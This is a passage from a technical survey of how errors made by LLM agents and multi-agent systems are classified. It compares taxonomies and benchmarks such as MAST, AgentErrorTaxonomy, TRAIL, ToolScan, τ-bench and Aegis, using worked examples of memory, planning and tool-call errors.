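The check also provides little evidence about causes, because it only measures which labels occur together. A weak model could repeat steps in one run and approve a bad result in another, which would keep the correlation low even though both failures had the same cause. One missing instruction could also produce two failures in the same run and raise the correlation between their categories. Low correlations are a good reason to count the three categories separately, but they don't establish that each needs its own fix.

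### The organisational argument and its critics

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better base models will not be enough to eliminate all the failures in MAST. They reason that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically if the organization structure is flawed". *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) introduces this passage with "the study finds", which presents the conjecture as a result.

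The idea comes from research on human organisations. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are to be expected in systems such as nuclear power plants, where parts interact in ways nobody planned and a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Small faults can combine to cause an accident even when every operator is competent. Other researchers studied high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, which do dangerous work with few accidents. They attributed this record to how the organisations divide authority and check work. Cemri and colleagues connect some of their failure modes to such practices. For example, an agent that fails to ask for clarification goes against the practice of deferring to whoever has the relevant expertise.

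Perrow and the high-reliability researchers disagree about how much good organisation can achieve, since Perrow thought some accidents in such systems were unavoidable. The conjecture combines his diagnosis with their remedy. The analogy also assumes that the individuals are competent. An aircraft carrier's crew has been selected and trained, so it makes sense to look next at how the crew works together, but nobody had shown that agents built on GPT-4o were competent in this sense.

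The main objection is that MAST's traces can't test the conjecture. In the two-agent invoice run, a designer could eliminate the error without changing the models by requiring every amount to carry a currency. A stronger model in the second role might also eliminate it, with the same organisation, by noticing that the currencies were missing and asking for them. The trace is consistent with either repair, so it can't show whether the model or the organisation was at fault. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the model while keeping the organisation fixed, and then do the reverse. MAST-Data includes runs with different models, but they all belong to roughly one period and can't show which failures a much stronger model would leave. Cemri and colleagues' redesigns of ChatDev show at most that organisation matters, which is a weaker claim than that better models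 won't suffice.

Some failures in multi-agent systems are clearly failures of ability. *MASLab* (2025), which collects many multi-agent methods in one codebase, examined the AgentVerse framework running on a 14-billion-parameter model. In one step, the model has to list a set number of agents in a fixed format, and it often failed to do so. These format errors accounted for 53% of the failures on one general-knowledge benchmark and 57% on a mathematics benchmark. A better model would be an obvious remedy. The percentages are not typical, since *MASLab* picked out this case for study as an outlier.

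Even the coordination failures may depend on model capability. *ToMAS* attributes inter-agent misalignment to agents that do not correctly track the roles, knowledge or intentions of others, and presents this as evidence against capability being the main cause. But tracking what another agent knows is itself a capability, and *ToMAS* is a benchmark for measuring it.

Multi-agent designs are also hard to compare because they usually differ in information as well as organisation, a point Nechepurenko and Shuvalov take from Ao and colleagues. If a planning agent can make more tool calls or read a longer transcript than the single agent it competes with, its better results may come from the extra information. To control for this, they gave five set-ups the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools and prompt template, and had each forecast, without web search, the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions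 from a prediction market. No difference between any two set-ups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With only 100 questions, the experiment could easily have missed real differences, so it doesn't support the organisational view and is at most weak evidence against it.

### Failures in discussion

MAST covers whole projects and has little detail on what agents do when they disagree. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied this in debates, where several agents worked on the same question. Each agent first answered alone. In later rounds it saw the other agents' answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could change its answer. Most debates outside programming ended when the agents agreed or after five rounds, and a moderator chose the answer if they still differed.

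Pitre and colleagues ran 7,300 task instances from eight datasets, including medical, financial and ethical questions and programming problems. The agents used open-weight models with between 3 and 120 billion parameters. They gave a wrong final answer in 3,543 runs, and the taxonomy is based on the 3,211 of these that went beyond the first round. The researchers fixed six broad categories in advance. A language model then summarised each failed debate and proposed labels, which the researchers merged and clustered into finer types. As a check, three annotators described the errors in each of 200 failed debates without seeing the taxonomy, and 93.4% of the errors they described fitted one of the finer types.

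Recovery failures, in which agents do not use a correction or a better answer, appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates. Consensus failures, such as agreeing too early, appeared in 83.4%. For comparison, Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 debates that ended correctly. The next table shows the share of debates with each kind of error for the six datasets that don't involve programming.

| Category | Successful debates | Failed debates |
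|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and task understanding | 35% | 35% |
| Tool and evidence use | 39% | 38% |
| Communication and deliberation | 35% | 18% |
| Consensus and decision | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery and correction | 37% | 94% |
| Coordination and orchestration | 14% | 53% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups. Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful groups also make mistakes but recover from them. The comparison exaggerates this difference. A debate that ends wrongly after several rounds has, almost by definition, failed to recover, so a figure near 95% is to be expected. The labelling also differed, because the model that labelled the successes did not know the outcome, while the instructions for the failures presupposed that something had gone wrong. Pitre and colleagues use this difference to explain why communication errors oddly look more common in successes, and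 they interpret only the large gaps.

The answers give firmer evidence because nobody has to label them. When the initial majority was wrong, it stayed wrong about two-thirds of the time, though most wrong majorities recovered on medical questions. In 13.5% of debates, a minority of agents started with the right answer but failed to change the result. In another 5.8%, the minority succeeded.

Pitre and colleagues also varied one feature of the design at a time on the same questions, which is not possible with MAST's traces. Increasing the team from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became rarer, but the larger groups more often suppressed a correct minority. Giving the agents explicit roles had no detectable effect, and adding a supervisor reduced swinging between answers but not failures overall. Letting the agents retrieve evidence cut the failure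 rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. In debates, reorganising the team therefore mostly changed the kinds of failure rather than their frequency. This is some evidence against the organisational view, although a debate about one question is a much simpler organisation than a simulated software company.

### The collaboration tax

In a debate every agent can read the whole question, so none of them strictly needs the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, used puzzles that two agents can solve only by combining what they know. One agent might see half of a maze and its partner the other half. For each model, they compared one agent that had the complete puzzle with two copies of the same model that had half each and could exchange messages:

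tax = (average score of one agent with everything) − (average score of the pair)

Scores run from 0 to 1. If the single agent averages 0.9 and the pair 0.6, the tax is 0.3. The puzzles are easy for a single agent, so a large tax suggests that the exchange between the agents lowered the score, not the difficulty of the puzzle. Sun and colleagues measured the tax on 32 tasks with 11 models, running each combination 50 times.

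To find out where the conversations broke down, they clustered 700 descriptions of failures, written by a language model, into 16 themes. They then arranged the themes in four stages, following research on how people in conversation establish that they understand each other:

1. **Grounding:** every claim goes back to something one of the agents was given. The pair fails here if an agent invents a fact.
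2. **Querying:** at least one agent asks its partner for a specific fact.
3. **Integration:** before the decisive claim, an agent sets out the facts from both halves together.
4. **Re-derivation:** the agent that receives a proposed answer works it out again before either agent ends the conversation.

In the two-agent invoice run, these stages subdivide what MAST would classify as a failure to ask for clarification and a lack of verification. The second agent didn't ask for the currencies (querying), and nobody recomputed the total from the original invoices (re-derivation). It is easier to observe which stage failed than to judge whether the system was badly designed. The stages still overlap, since most failed conversations broke down at two or more of them. Human experts agreed on the stages only moderately to substantially (κ between 0.40 and 0.69).

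Sun and colleagues next added four instructions to the agents' prompts, one for each stage. Together these closed 38.3% of the gap between the pairs and the single agents, give or take about 14 percentage points. Leaving out the instruction to re-derive the answer reduced this to 9.9%, while leaving out the one on integration made little difference. Re-derivation was the most important instruction on spatial puzzles, and querying was the most important on puzzles where the agents had to satisfy a set of constraints.

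They argue that a lack of reasoning ability could not be fixed so easily, and that the failures must therefore come from the conversation. The result is good evidence that pairs of agents running the same model can do better under better rules, as the organisational view predicts. It is weaker evidence that ability doesn't matter, because an instruction to recompute an answer may compensate for a model that wouldn't otherwise do so.

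Sun and colleagues also found that more capable models lost steadily less of their solo success when they worked in pairs. The weakest lost roughly half of it, and the strongest lost much less. In another test, they mixed models while keeping the rules of the conversation the same. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, averaged 0.35. When GPT-5 replaced one of them, the average rose to between 0.71 and 0.76, depending on which agent went first, and two copies of GPT-5 reached 0.93. On these puzzles, using a better model fixed most of the failures without any change to how the agents were organised. The most capable models still did somewhat worse in pairs than alone, however, which fits Cemri and colleagues' view that ability alone is not enough.

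## Classifying errors by memory, reflection, planning and action

A developer whose agent works alone can change the agent's parts, such as its memory store or the prompt that makes it review its progress, but has no team of agents to reorganise. This is the main argument for labelling each error by the part that went wrong. In an example from *ProbeAgent* (2026), a file is missing because the command to write it failed. If the file were missing because the agent had never planned to write it, the developer would have to change a different part.

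### AgentErrorTaxonomy

*Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed AgentErrorTaxonomy, which assigns each error to one of five modules. An agent uses memory to recall what has happened so far, reflection to judge what the latest result means and how far the task has progressed, planning to choose what to do next, and action to turn the plan into a command. The fifth module, system, covers the tools, the environment and the limits on the run. The examples in the table are invented for illustration.

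| Module | Error type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Hallucination | The agent recalls washing a mug that it never washed |
| | Retrieval failure | It forgets that it has already searched a cabinet |
| | Over-simplification | It shortens "a blue shirt under 40 dollars" to "a blue shirt" |
| Reflection | Progress misjudgment | It believes that it has moved both books when it has moved one |
| | Outcome misinterpretation | It takes the reply "nothing happens" as a sign of success |
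| Planning | Inefficient planning | It plans to search the bedrooms for a saucepan before the kitchen |
| | Constraint ignorance | It plans to buy a 55-dollar shirt although it has noted the limit of 40 |
| Action | Format error | It writes a command that the environment cannot parse |
| | Parameter error | It opens drawer 3 when it needs drawer 2 |
| | Misalignment | Its plan is to open the fridge, but its command opens the microwave |
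| System | Step limit | The run reaches its maximum number of steps |
| | Tool failure | A search service does not respond |
| | Environment error | The simulator rejects a valid command |

The system module is less uniform than the other four. A tool failure can cause a run to fail, but reaching a step limit is usually only how the run ended. For example, an agent that keeps repeating the same actions because of a false memory will reach the limit, but the false memory caused the failure.

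Zhu, Liu and colleagues also released AgentErrorBench, a set of 200 failed runs with expert labels. Half of the runs come from ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent moves around a house and handles objects. The rest are split evenly between WebShop, a simulated online shop, and GAIA, a set of questions that call for web searches and file reading. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) reused the benchmark in *TRAJDEBUG* and counted an average of 60 steps per run in ALFWorld, 52 in WebShop and 29 in GAIA. They left out one GAIA run because it had no label for its critical error.

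The benchmark's selection of runs limits what its labels can show about agents in general. Half of the runs come from one game, so any overall share of memory or planning errors depends heavily on how agents fail at finding and moving household objects. The benchmark also has no successful runs for comparison.

### A false memory and its consequences

Suppose that an agent in ALFWorld has to put a clean mug in the coffee machine. At each step, the scaffold makes the model write a memory entry, a reflection and a plan before it gives a command. The run goes like this:

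1. The agent finds a mug on the counter and picks it up.
2. It walks to the sink.
3. Its memory entry reads "I picked up the mug and washed it", although it never gave the command to wash it. It plans to take the mug to the coffee machine and walks there.
4. It puts the mug in the machine.
5. The environment doesn't report success. The agent's reflection is that the task is complete, and it wanders around the kitchen until the run reaches its step limit.

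To label this run, an annotator can compare each module's output with the information that module had. The memory entry at step 3 contradicts the record of steps 1 and 2. The plan is bad for the task, but it would be right if the agent were holding a clean mug. The command at step 4 carries out the plan exactly. The annotator would label the root cause as a memory error (hallucination) at step 3, because a correct entry would probably have led the same planner to wash the mug.

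The reflection at step 5 is a separate error, a progress misjudgment. The environment had not reported success, which was new evidence that something was wrong, but the agent ignored it. The module that made the first error isn't always the best one to change. Here, a developer might reasonably repair the reflection first, because a better check at that point would catch many kinds of false memories.

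Memory and reflection are also hard to separate when an agent stores its reflections. *Honest Lying* examines agents that retry a failed task and carry their reflections from one attempt to the next. The agents stayed stuck in 16 ALFWorld environments, and none of their 121 reflections mentioned the object the task required. Each false statement began as a reflection and then served as a memory, so an annotator could reasonably classify it as either a reflection error or a memory error.

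To correct false reflections, *Honest Lying* replaced the agent's open-ended account of its failure with information that a program extracted from the trace. The share of reflections that mentioned the right object rose from 0% to 86%, but the agents solved only 3 of the 16 environments. The false reflections were therefore probably one obstacle among several.

### How often errors cascade

*AgentDebug*, the ICML 2026 version of Zhu, Liu and colleagues' paper, gives cascading errors as the main reason to identify the module responsible for a failure. A single root-cause error spreads through later decisions until the task fails, so correcting it should prevent the errors that follow. The paper reports a 26% relative improvement in task success from feedback that targets the root cause.

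Qi, Yin and colleagues tracked what happens to errors after they occur. Three annotators marked every faulty step in 50 failed runs from AgentErrorBench and a second collection, Who&When. They found 381 errors, more than seven per run, and counted one in each run as critical. Of the other 331, the agents later corrected 62%, while 31% persisted to the end and 7% remained but had no effect. Most errors in these runs therefore did not cascade, even though every run failed. An annotator who labels each faulty module without following its consequences would mostly record mistakes that the agent later corrected.

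Qi, Yin and colleagues labelled another 486 failed runs by the phase in which the critical error arose (planning, reasoning, action, observation or verification). Reasoning accounted for 61% of the critical errors in simulated customer service and 57% in software repair. They take this to suggest that agents go wrong mainly when interpreting the information they have gathered. The finding is plausible, but it gives a developer little help in choosing which part of an agent to change. AgentErrorTaxonomy has no reasoning module, so an annotator using it would have to distribute these errors among memory, reflection and planning.

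### Three other divisions

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) starts from the logs that engineers already keep. It uses runs recorded in OpenTelemetry, a standard format that divides a run into spans, each covering one operation such as a call to a model or a tool. Its taxonomy covers faults outside the model, including expired or missing credentials and wrong tool descriptions, in much more detail than AgentErrorTaxonomy does.

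*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides failures into reasoning, control flow and action. It classifies a failure by where it appears in the trace, which is a more modest aim than identifying the part responsible. The table lists its ten categories beside the twenty in *TRAIL*, in shortened form.

| Scheme | Division | Error types |
|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues | Reasoning | Invented facts; invented tool results or abilities; poor retrieval; misread tool output; misunderstood problem; wrong choice of tool; wrong format; disregard of instructions |
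| | System execution | Wrong tool definition; faulty set-up; rate limit; failed authentication; service error; missing resource; exhausted resources; timeout |
| | Planning and coordination | Loss of context or instructions; needless repetition of tool calls; drift from the goal; poor organisation of subtasks |
| Bi and colleagues | Reasoning | Use of wrong context; missing context; overlooked context; disregard of instructions |
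| | Control flow | Failure to stop; stopping too early; repeated steps |
| | Action | Action that contradicts the reasoning; faulty call to a tool; error while a tool runs |

Neither scheme has a separate division for memory or reflection. Deshpande and colleagues place forgotten information under planning, while Bi and colleagues place it under reasoning. The schemes also differ in which errors they assign to reasoning and which to action. In one *TRAIL* trace, the agent wrote that it would now call its search agent, but its code only printed the task on the screen. The annotators labelled this as a wrong choice of tool, which *TRAIL* classes as a reasoning error. Under Bi and colleagues' definitions, it is an action error because the action contradicts the reasoning.

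Four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging labelled the 841 errors in *TRAIL*'s 148 traces and rated the impact of each. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), which evaluates agents by how well their goals, plans and actions fit together, reports the ratings for the 117 traces from GAIA. Of the 570 errors in those traces, 47% were rated high-impact, 32% medium and 21% low. Counting all errors equally would therefore give a badly formatted printout the same weight as an invented search result.

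The other 31 traces come from software repairs and contain the remaining 271 errors, about 8.7 per trace compared with 4.9 for GAIA. Part of the difference may be deliberate, because Deshpande and colleagues gave the coding agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to produce more errors. The two sets also used different models (o3-mini for GAIA and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the repairs), so their error rates are weak evidence of which kind of task is harder for agents.

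Bi and colleagues tried to avoid doubtful labels by creating the failures themselves. For their AgentErrata dataset, they took successful agent runs and injected a fault of a known type, such as a repeated step or an ignored instruction, that made the task fail. The correct label is therefore known for each run, but their diagnostic tool, AgentScope, was still only 28% to 54% accurate. Injected faults may also be easier or harder to recognise than those agents produce on their own, so the dataset is a better test of diagnosis than of whether the ten categories suit ordinary failures.

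*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides errors more coarsely into decision-level errors, in what the agent chose to do, and execution-level errors, in how it carried out the choice. Language models assigned the labels, which had to work across 15 models and seven benchmarks, with more than 400,000 runs in total.

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) similarly separates system-level errors from task-level errors, partly because different methods can detect them. Fixed rules can find a tool call that the software failed to parse, but a person or a model has to judge the agent's reasoning. An unparseable call counts as a system-level error even though the model wrote it, so the split depends more on how an error can be detected than on which part of the agent caused it.

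### Are the modules real?

Assigning any module label requires knowing which part of the agent produced the error. This was easy in the mug example because the scaffold made the model write its memory, reflection and plan separately. Many agents instead produce a single block of reasoning followed by a tool call, so the annotator has to infer the modules.

The invoice run from the first section shows the difficulty. The agent may have dropped the currencies when it noted the three amounts, which would be a memory error. It may have kept the currencies but forgotten that the user wanted euros, which would be a planning error. Or it may have passed the wrong values to the calculator, which would be an action error. The trace contains the file contents and then the sum 400 + 250 + 300, which fits all three explanations. If the scaffold had required a memory entry before the calculation, an entry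 of "400, 250, 300" would point to memory, and "400 euros, 250 euros, 300 dollars" would point to a later module.

Published labels also contain inferences of this kind. In another *TRAIL* trace, the agent printed an entire output although it was instructed to print no more than 500 characters. The annotators labelled this a failure to retain context, which is in the planning and coordination category, but *TRAIL* also has a label for disregarding instructions, in the reasoning category. The right label depends on whether the model lost track of the rule or failed to apply it, and the line of code that printed the output is compatible with both.

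Software that organises a trace before anyone labels it can hide this uncertainty. AgentScope turns each step into a record with fields for its purpose, reasoning and action, and uses a language model to fill in some of what is only implicit in the raw trace. It then uses a model to check whether the action matches the previous step's purpose. If the agent never stated that purpose, the action is compared with an inferred one, and a mismatch may mean only that the inference was wrong.

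Even when an agent's output has separate headings for memory, planning and action, it can still be hard to tell which of them an error came from. The same model usually writes the memory entry, the plan and the command, often in a single response, so the "memory module" may be only a section of the prompt. A correct memory entry shows that the model could state the fact at that point, but not that it used the fact when it chose the command.

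Defenders of these schemes can reply that the labels describe functions, which need not correspond to separate parts of the agent. On this reading, a planning error is a poor choice of next step by an agent that had the right information, whatever produced the choice. People describe one another's mistakes this way without knowing which part of the brain was involved. In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues analysed around 10,000 runs of seven models to identify the abilities that the agents lacked. *AgentHallu* sorts the hallucinations in 693 runs by whether they arose in planning, retrieval, reasoning, interaction with people or tool use. Its runs come from seven agent frameworks, and labels that depended on one framework's modules would not have applied to the others.

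Classifying errors by function is easiest to defend when annotators can tell from the text which function failed. *ACCORD* (2026) gives a good example in its annotation of failed runs by GPT-5-mini using ReAct, a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting without separate modules. For tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, the central distinction is whether the information the agent needed was already in its context when it acted. An agent that never looked the information up, or assumed a value, had incomplete context, while one whose action contradicted information in its context had overlooked it. The two failures call for different repairs, and an annotator can tell them apart by searching the trace. The sample was small, with 30 failed runs from AppWorld and 30 from ALFWorld.

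Another way to test a function is to question the model about it directly. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) scores separately whether a system reads the facts of a situation correctly and whether it picks the right action. On ALFWorld, 81% of the errors made by Gemma, a Google model, followed a correct reading, as did 66% of those made by a system called JEV. Some reference labels were wrong because several containers can share a location in the simulator and the dataset recorded only one of them. Excluding the affected records raised the figures to 89% and 71%. To the extent that a correct answer shows understanding, most of these errors came from choosing the wrong action rather than misunderstanding the scene.

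Qi, Yin and colleagues reduce the guesswork by adding a second label for whether the error contradicted the task instructions, the earlier history or another statement in the same step. Their automated method accepts an error only if it can quote both the wrong statement and the text it conflicts with. The mug error contradicts the history whether an annotator attributes it to memory, reflection or reasoning. In the customer-service runs, 52% of critical errors conflicted with the task and 46% with the history. The second label divides the failures more evenly than the first, which puts 61% of them under reasoning, and an annotator can verify the second label from the trace.

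Functional labels weaken the argument that a label identifies the part to change. When Zhu, Li and colleagues moved GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, from a benchmark's original scaffold to their own, its success rate on database tasks rose from 36.7% to 63.3%. The traces suggest that most of the gain came from fewer parsing failures, because the new scaffold used structured tool calls where the old one required commands in plain text. "Format error" would have been an accurate label for those failures under the old scaffold. A developer could have used it to find the fix, but someone comparing models might have concluded that GPT-3.5-Turbo was bad at databases.

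## Error categories for tool and function calls

Labelling errors in tool calls takes less guesswork than labelling errors in memory or planning, because every tool comes with a description of what it accepts, and a program can check calls against it. Several researchers therefore start with what is wrong with the call and consider the causes later.

In the invoice run, a program that checks the form of each call could have flagged the email call with the field "recipient" immediately, and would give it the same label every time. But the agent corrected that mistake itself. The program would have missed the error in the calculator call that added dollars to euros, because the call contained three valid numbers.

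### One function and its errors

Suppose that the agent in the invoice run also had a currency tool:

`convert(amount: number, from: currency code, to: currency code, date: optional)`

The permitted currency codes are EUR, USD and GBP, and the tool uses today's rate if the call omits the date. The user wants the rate for 31 March, so the correct call is `convert(amount=300, from="USD", to="EUR", date="2026-03-31")`. In this example, it returns 260. The table shows how this step could go wrong and what an annotator needs to detect each error.

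| Error | Example | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Unparseable output | The call has no closing bracket | Parser |
| Invented function | `exchange(...)`, which is not among the tools | Schema check |
| Missing required argument | The call leaves out `to` | Schema check |
| Wrong argument name | `currency="EUR"` instead of `to="EUR"` | Schema check |
| Invented argument | The call adds `rounding="up"` | Schema check |
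| Wrong type | `amount="three hundred"` | Schema check |
| Value that is not permitted | `from="dollars"` | Schema check |
| Permitted but wrong value | `from="GBP"` | Correct answer |
| Missing optional argument | The call leaves out `date` | Correct answer |
| Wrong function | `estimate_fee(...)`, a real tool that returns the bank's charge | Correct answer |
| Missing call | The agent never converts the dollars | Correct answer |
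| Needless call | The agent converts 400 euros into euros | Correct answer or judgement |
| Repeated call | The agent sends the correct call twice | Program for the repetition, judgement for the harm |
| Misread result | The tool returns 260, but the agent adds 300 to the total | Judgement |

A schema is the machine-readable part of a tool's description. It specifies the argument names, which arguments are required, and the types and values each accepts. Checking a call against the schema requires no other information, so a developer can check every call a deployed agent makes. Detecting a value that is permitted but wrong requires someone to have worked out the right call in advance, which usually happens only in a benchmark. A person or a language model has to read the trace to find errors that require judgement.

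The tool's designer partly decides which errors a schema check can detect. If `from` accepted any text, "dollars" would pass the check. If `date` were required, omitting it would cause a rejection instead of a slightly wrong total that nobody notices.

*TOBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with documents and images, has categories that roughly follow this distinction. A "hallucinated parameter" is an argument name or option that the tool doesn't support, while a "parameter object selection error" is a reference to the wrong target, such as the wrong worksheet. Some wrong targets, such as a path to a nonexistent image, fall between the two because their form is valid and the error appears only when the tool looks for the file.

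*ToolFailBench* (2026) concentrates on errors around the call. Its four labels cover skipping a needed tool, ignoring its result, fabricating output, and using a tool unnecessarily. A missing call is especially hard to label because the trace contains no call to inspect. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) has a separate label for runs in which the agent never makes the critical call, but a language model assigned the labels to its more than 3,600 failure traces.

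### Call errors in benchmarks

Early benchmarks mostly reported whether an agent succeeded. *ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark first called SpecTool, also identifies seven types of error: insufficient calls, repeated calls, an invented function name, an invalid format, and a wrong argument name, type or value. Its 150 queries, filtered from 600 generated with GPT-4, cover ten areas, including films, patents and sport. Human annotators marked several acceptable ways to answer them.

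For each call, a program checked the format, the function name, the argument names and the argument types. It ran the call only if all four were correct, and otherwise told the model what was wrong. Kokane and colleagues found insufficient calls and wrong values by comparing the run with the acceptable solutions and counting errors against the closest one. They then scored each error type, with 1 as the best result:

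score = 1 − (calls with the error) / (maximum number of steps allowed)

Models with similar success rates can have different error scores. A January 2024 version of GPT-4 succeeded on 73% of the queries and a May 2024 version of GPT-4o on 70%, but they scored 0.84 and 0.59 on insufficient calls. GPT models often answered only the first part of a query with several parts. These models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The formula also divides by the steps allowed rather than the calls made, so a model that stops early has fewer chances to make a mistake and can look more accurate than it is.

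Some of the seven labels in *ToolScan* cover more than their names suggest. The paper counts a missing required argument as a wrong value, although a schema check could detect it. If an agent searches patents by title when it should search by title and date, it has chosen the wrong function, but *ToolScan* discusses this under insufficient calls because "incorrect function name" covers only functions that do not exist. The list is best taken from the original paper, because *PALADIN* (2025) includes hallucinated tool output among the seven patterns it attributes to *ToolScan*, and that is not one of the original's types.

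Other schemes group the same errors more broadly. *AgentRx* (2026) has one category, "invalid invocation", for malformed inputs, missing arguments and values that fail a schema check. This is enough to find out whether bad calls cause failures, but a developer rewriting a tool's description needs to know which argument the models get wrong.

The checks can also give an agent feedback that helps it fix an error, often on its next attempt. Kokane and colleagues found that models quickly corrected argument names and types when they received this feedback, but often repeated errors such as a wrong function name when they didn't.

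The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) compares each call a model makes with a reference answer. Some of its tests need a single function call and others need several in parallel, according to NVIDIA's guide *BFCL Evaluation Type*. Llama Stack, an open-source toolkit that added the leaderboard's third version, compares the syntax tree of the model's call with that of the reference. A syntax tree represents a call as a function name with its arguments, so a difference in spacing doesn't count as an error. This comparison can detect wrong names, types and values, but only where someone has written a reference answer.

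BFCL also tests whether a model correctly decides whether to make a call. In "irrelevance" tests the right response is to make none, and in "relevance" tests the model has to make one. Llama Stack's scoring code counts text it cannot parse as no call. That is reasonable when a model explains that none of the tools will help, but a model that attempts a needless call and garbles it would get the same passing label on an irrelevance test.

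### Wrong values in valid calls

Agents can choose the right tool and still give it the wrong values. *τ-bench* (2024) tests customer-service agents that talk to a simulated user and change records in a database. Its creators examined 115 runs of GPT-4o on retail tasks, of which 40 failed. In four of these, the task instructions contained a typing error or an ambiguity. The other 36 divide as follows:

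| Failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong argument or wrong information | 55% | The agent exchanges a lamp for one that does not fit the customer's preferences |
| Wrong decision | 25% | The agent exchanges one item, although the shop allows only one exchange call and the customer wanted two exchanges |
| Partly resolved request | 19% | The customer wants the address corrected on all orders, but the agent stops after checking one |

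A schema check would detect none of these examples, because each call has the right form. The error shows only when somebody compares the call with the customer's request or the shop's rules. The largest group isn't limited to tool calls, since it includes agents that told the customer a wrong price.

*τ-bench* also counted calls with a user, product, order or item ID that did not exist. GPT-4o averaged 0.46 such calls per retail task and GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 2.08. When GPT-3.5-Turbo had to write its calls as ordinary text instead of using its built-in function-call format, its average rose to 6.34. The call format can therefore greatly affect how often a model appears to invent values.

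Error labels that depend on a reference answer can be wrong if that answer is wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run in τ²-bench, the successor to *τ-bench*, in which a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked for the total cost of the others. The agent made all five expected tool calls correctly and reported $708, the total for the two remaining reservations. The benchmark marked the run as a failure because its reference answer, $1,628, included the cancelled flights.

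Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, looked more closely at how agents fill in arguments. Three annotators derived five categories from the traces of ToolLLaMA, a model trained to use tools:

- **Missing information:** the call leaves out arguments that the task requires.
- **Redundant information:** the call adds a valid restriction that the user did not ask for, such as a limit on the number of results.
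- **Hallucinated name:** the call uses an argument name that the tool does not recognise.
- **Task deviation:** a value does not match the user's request.
- **Specification mismatch:** a value breaks the tool's rules on type, range or format.

In one example, a user asks about Australia and the tool requires a region abbreviation. If the agent enters "Australia", the tool rejects the call, which is a specification mismatch. Entering "US" is a task deviation, because the tool accepts the value but returns results for the wrong country. The agent can notice and correct the rejected call much more easily.

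The annotators revised the categories until their agreement (κ) exceeded 0.9, so that score doesn't measure how well new annotators would agree.

Xiong and colleagues next tested what causes the errors. They collected 600 runs for each of four models, including GPT-4o-mini, and treated the original calls as correct. They altered the tool descriptions, the user's query or the tools' output in 15 ways and checked how the calls changed. Stating the wrong data type in a tool's description caused specification mismatches in 20.5% to 24% of runs, depending on the model, while no other alteration caused them in more than 7.3% of runs. Removing a detail from the user's query caused task deviation in 42% to 59% of runs. Invented argument names, which Xiong and colleagues attribute mainly to the models, appeared in less than 4% of runs under every alteration.

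The large effects are convincing, but the smaller ones may reflect ordinary variation between runs. Changing the style of the key names in a tool's output doesn't change its meaning, yet GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini showed task deviation in about a fifth of runs, compared with under 1% for ToolLLaMA. The first two models probably fill in some arguments differently each time, whatever the input. The figures for missing details are also hard to interpret because the tests had only one turn, so an agent that should have asked the user for the missing detail could not get a reply.

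More than half of the failed runs contained several kinds of argument error. For example, redundant information often occurred with task deviation. Counting errors by type therefore overstates the number of separate problems.

### Faults in the design of tools

If a wrong tool description can cause a fifth of calls to break the rules, some of the responsibility lies outside the model. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) bases its taxonomy on this idea. The study covers 142 failed traces, with 3,656 turns between agent and environment, from five kinds of task: airline bookings, retail orders, file handling, customer records and medical records. The agents used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini or o3.

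Song and colleagues treated each tool call as a subtask and split calls that involve more than one operation. For example, they split changing a flight reservation into judging whether the airline's rules allow the change and then making it. They labelled the first subtask that failed and ignored errors that the agent corrected and that did not affect the result. For five of the six failure modes, they also proposed a change to the tools.

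| Failure mode | Definition | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| State-space navigation | The agent does not find all the data it needs | Tools indicate what data remains |
| State awareness | The agent is mistaken about where it is, such as which folder is open | Tools report each change of state |
| Tool output processing | The agent makes an error when it compares, sorts or calculates with results | Tools return results already sorted or calculated |
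| Domain rule violation | The agent takes a forbidden action or refuses an allowed one | Tools check the rules and mark what is allowed |
| User instruction following | The agent does not do what the user specified | None |
| Resource exhaustion | The agent exceeds its limit on turns or text | Tools also run the call that usually comes next |

The medical tasks show the clearest case of a design fault. A tool for retrieving patient records returned only part of a patient's history by default, and agents often continued as if they had all of it. Their calls were valid and they read the results correctly, but the tool did not clearly indicate that more records existed. Navigation failures made up at least 90% of the medical failures for each model, including o3, the strongest reasoner of the three, so better reasoning alone did not remove the problem. These percentages do not show how often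 each model failed.

Song and colleagues changed the tool to report how many records existed and how many it had returned. With GPT-4.1, navigation failures on 30 medical tasks fell from ten to none. Four runs now exceeded their resource limits because the agents retrieved more data, and one broke a medical rule. Across all five kinds of task, GPT-4.1's failures fell from 53 to 32 on the 150 tasks used for the analysis. Averaged over the models, success rates improved less on held-out tasks (7.0%) than on the analysed ones (11.8%).

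These results show that developers can prevent many failures by changing the tools. They don't establish that the tools were at fault each time, because some of the changes do part of the agent's work for it. A tool that sorts products by price helps an agent that sorts badly, but few people would call an unsorted list defective. Song and colleagues also found that the models could do the failed calculations when given only the relevant numbers, and they attribute the failures to distraction by the surrounding text. If so, the cause is partly the model and partly what the scaffold gives it to read.

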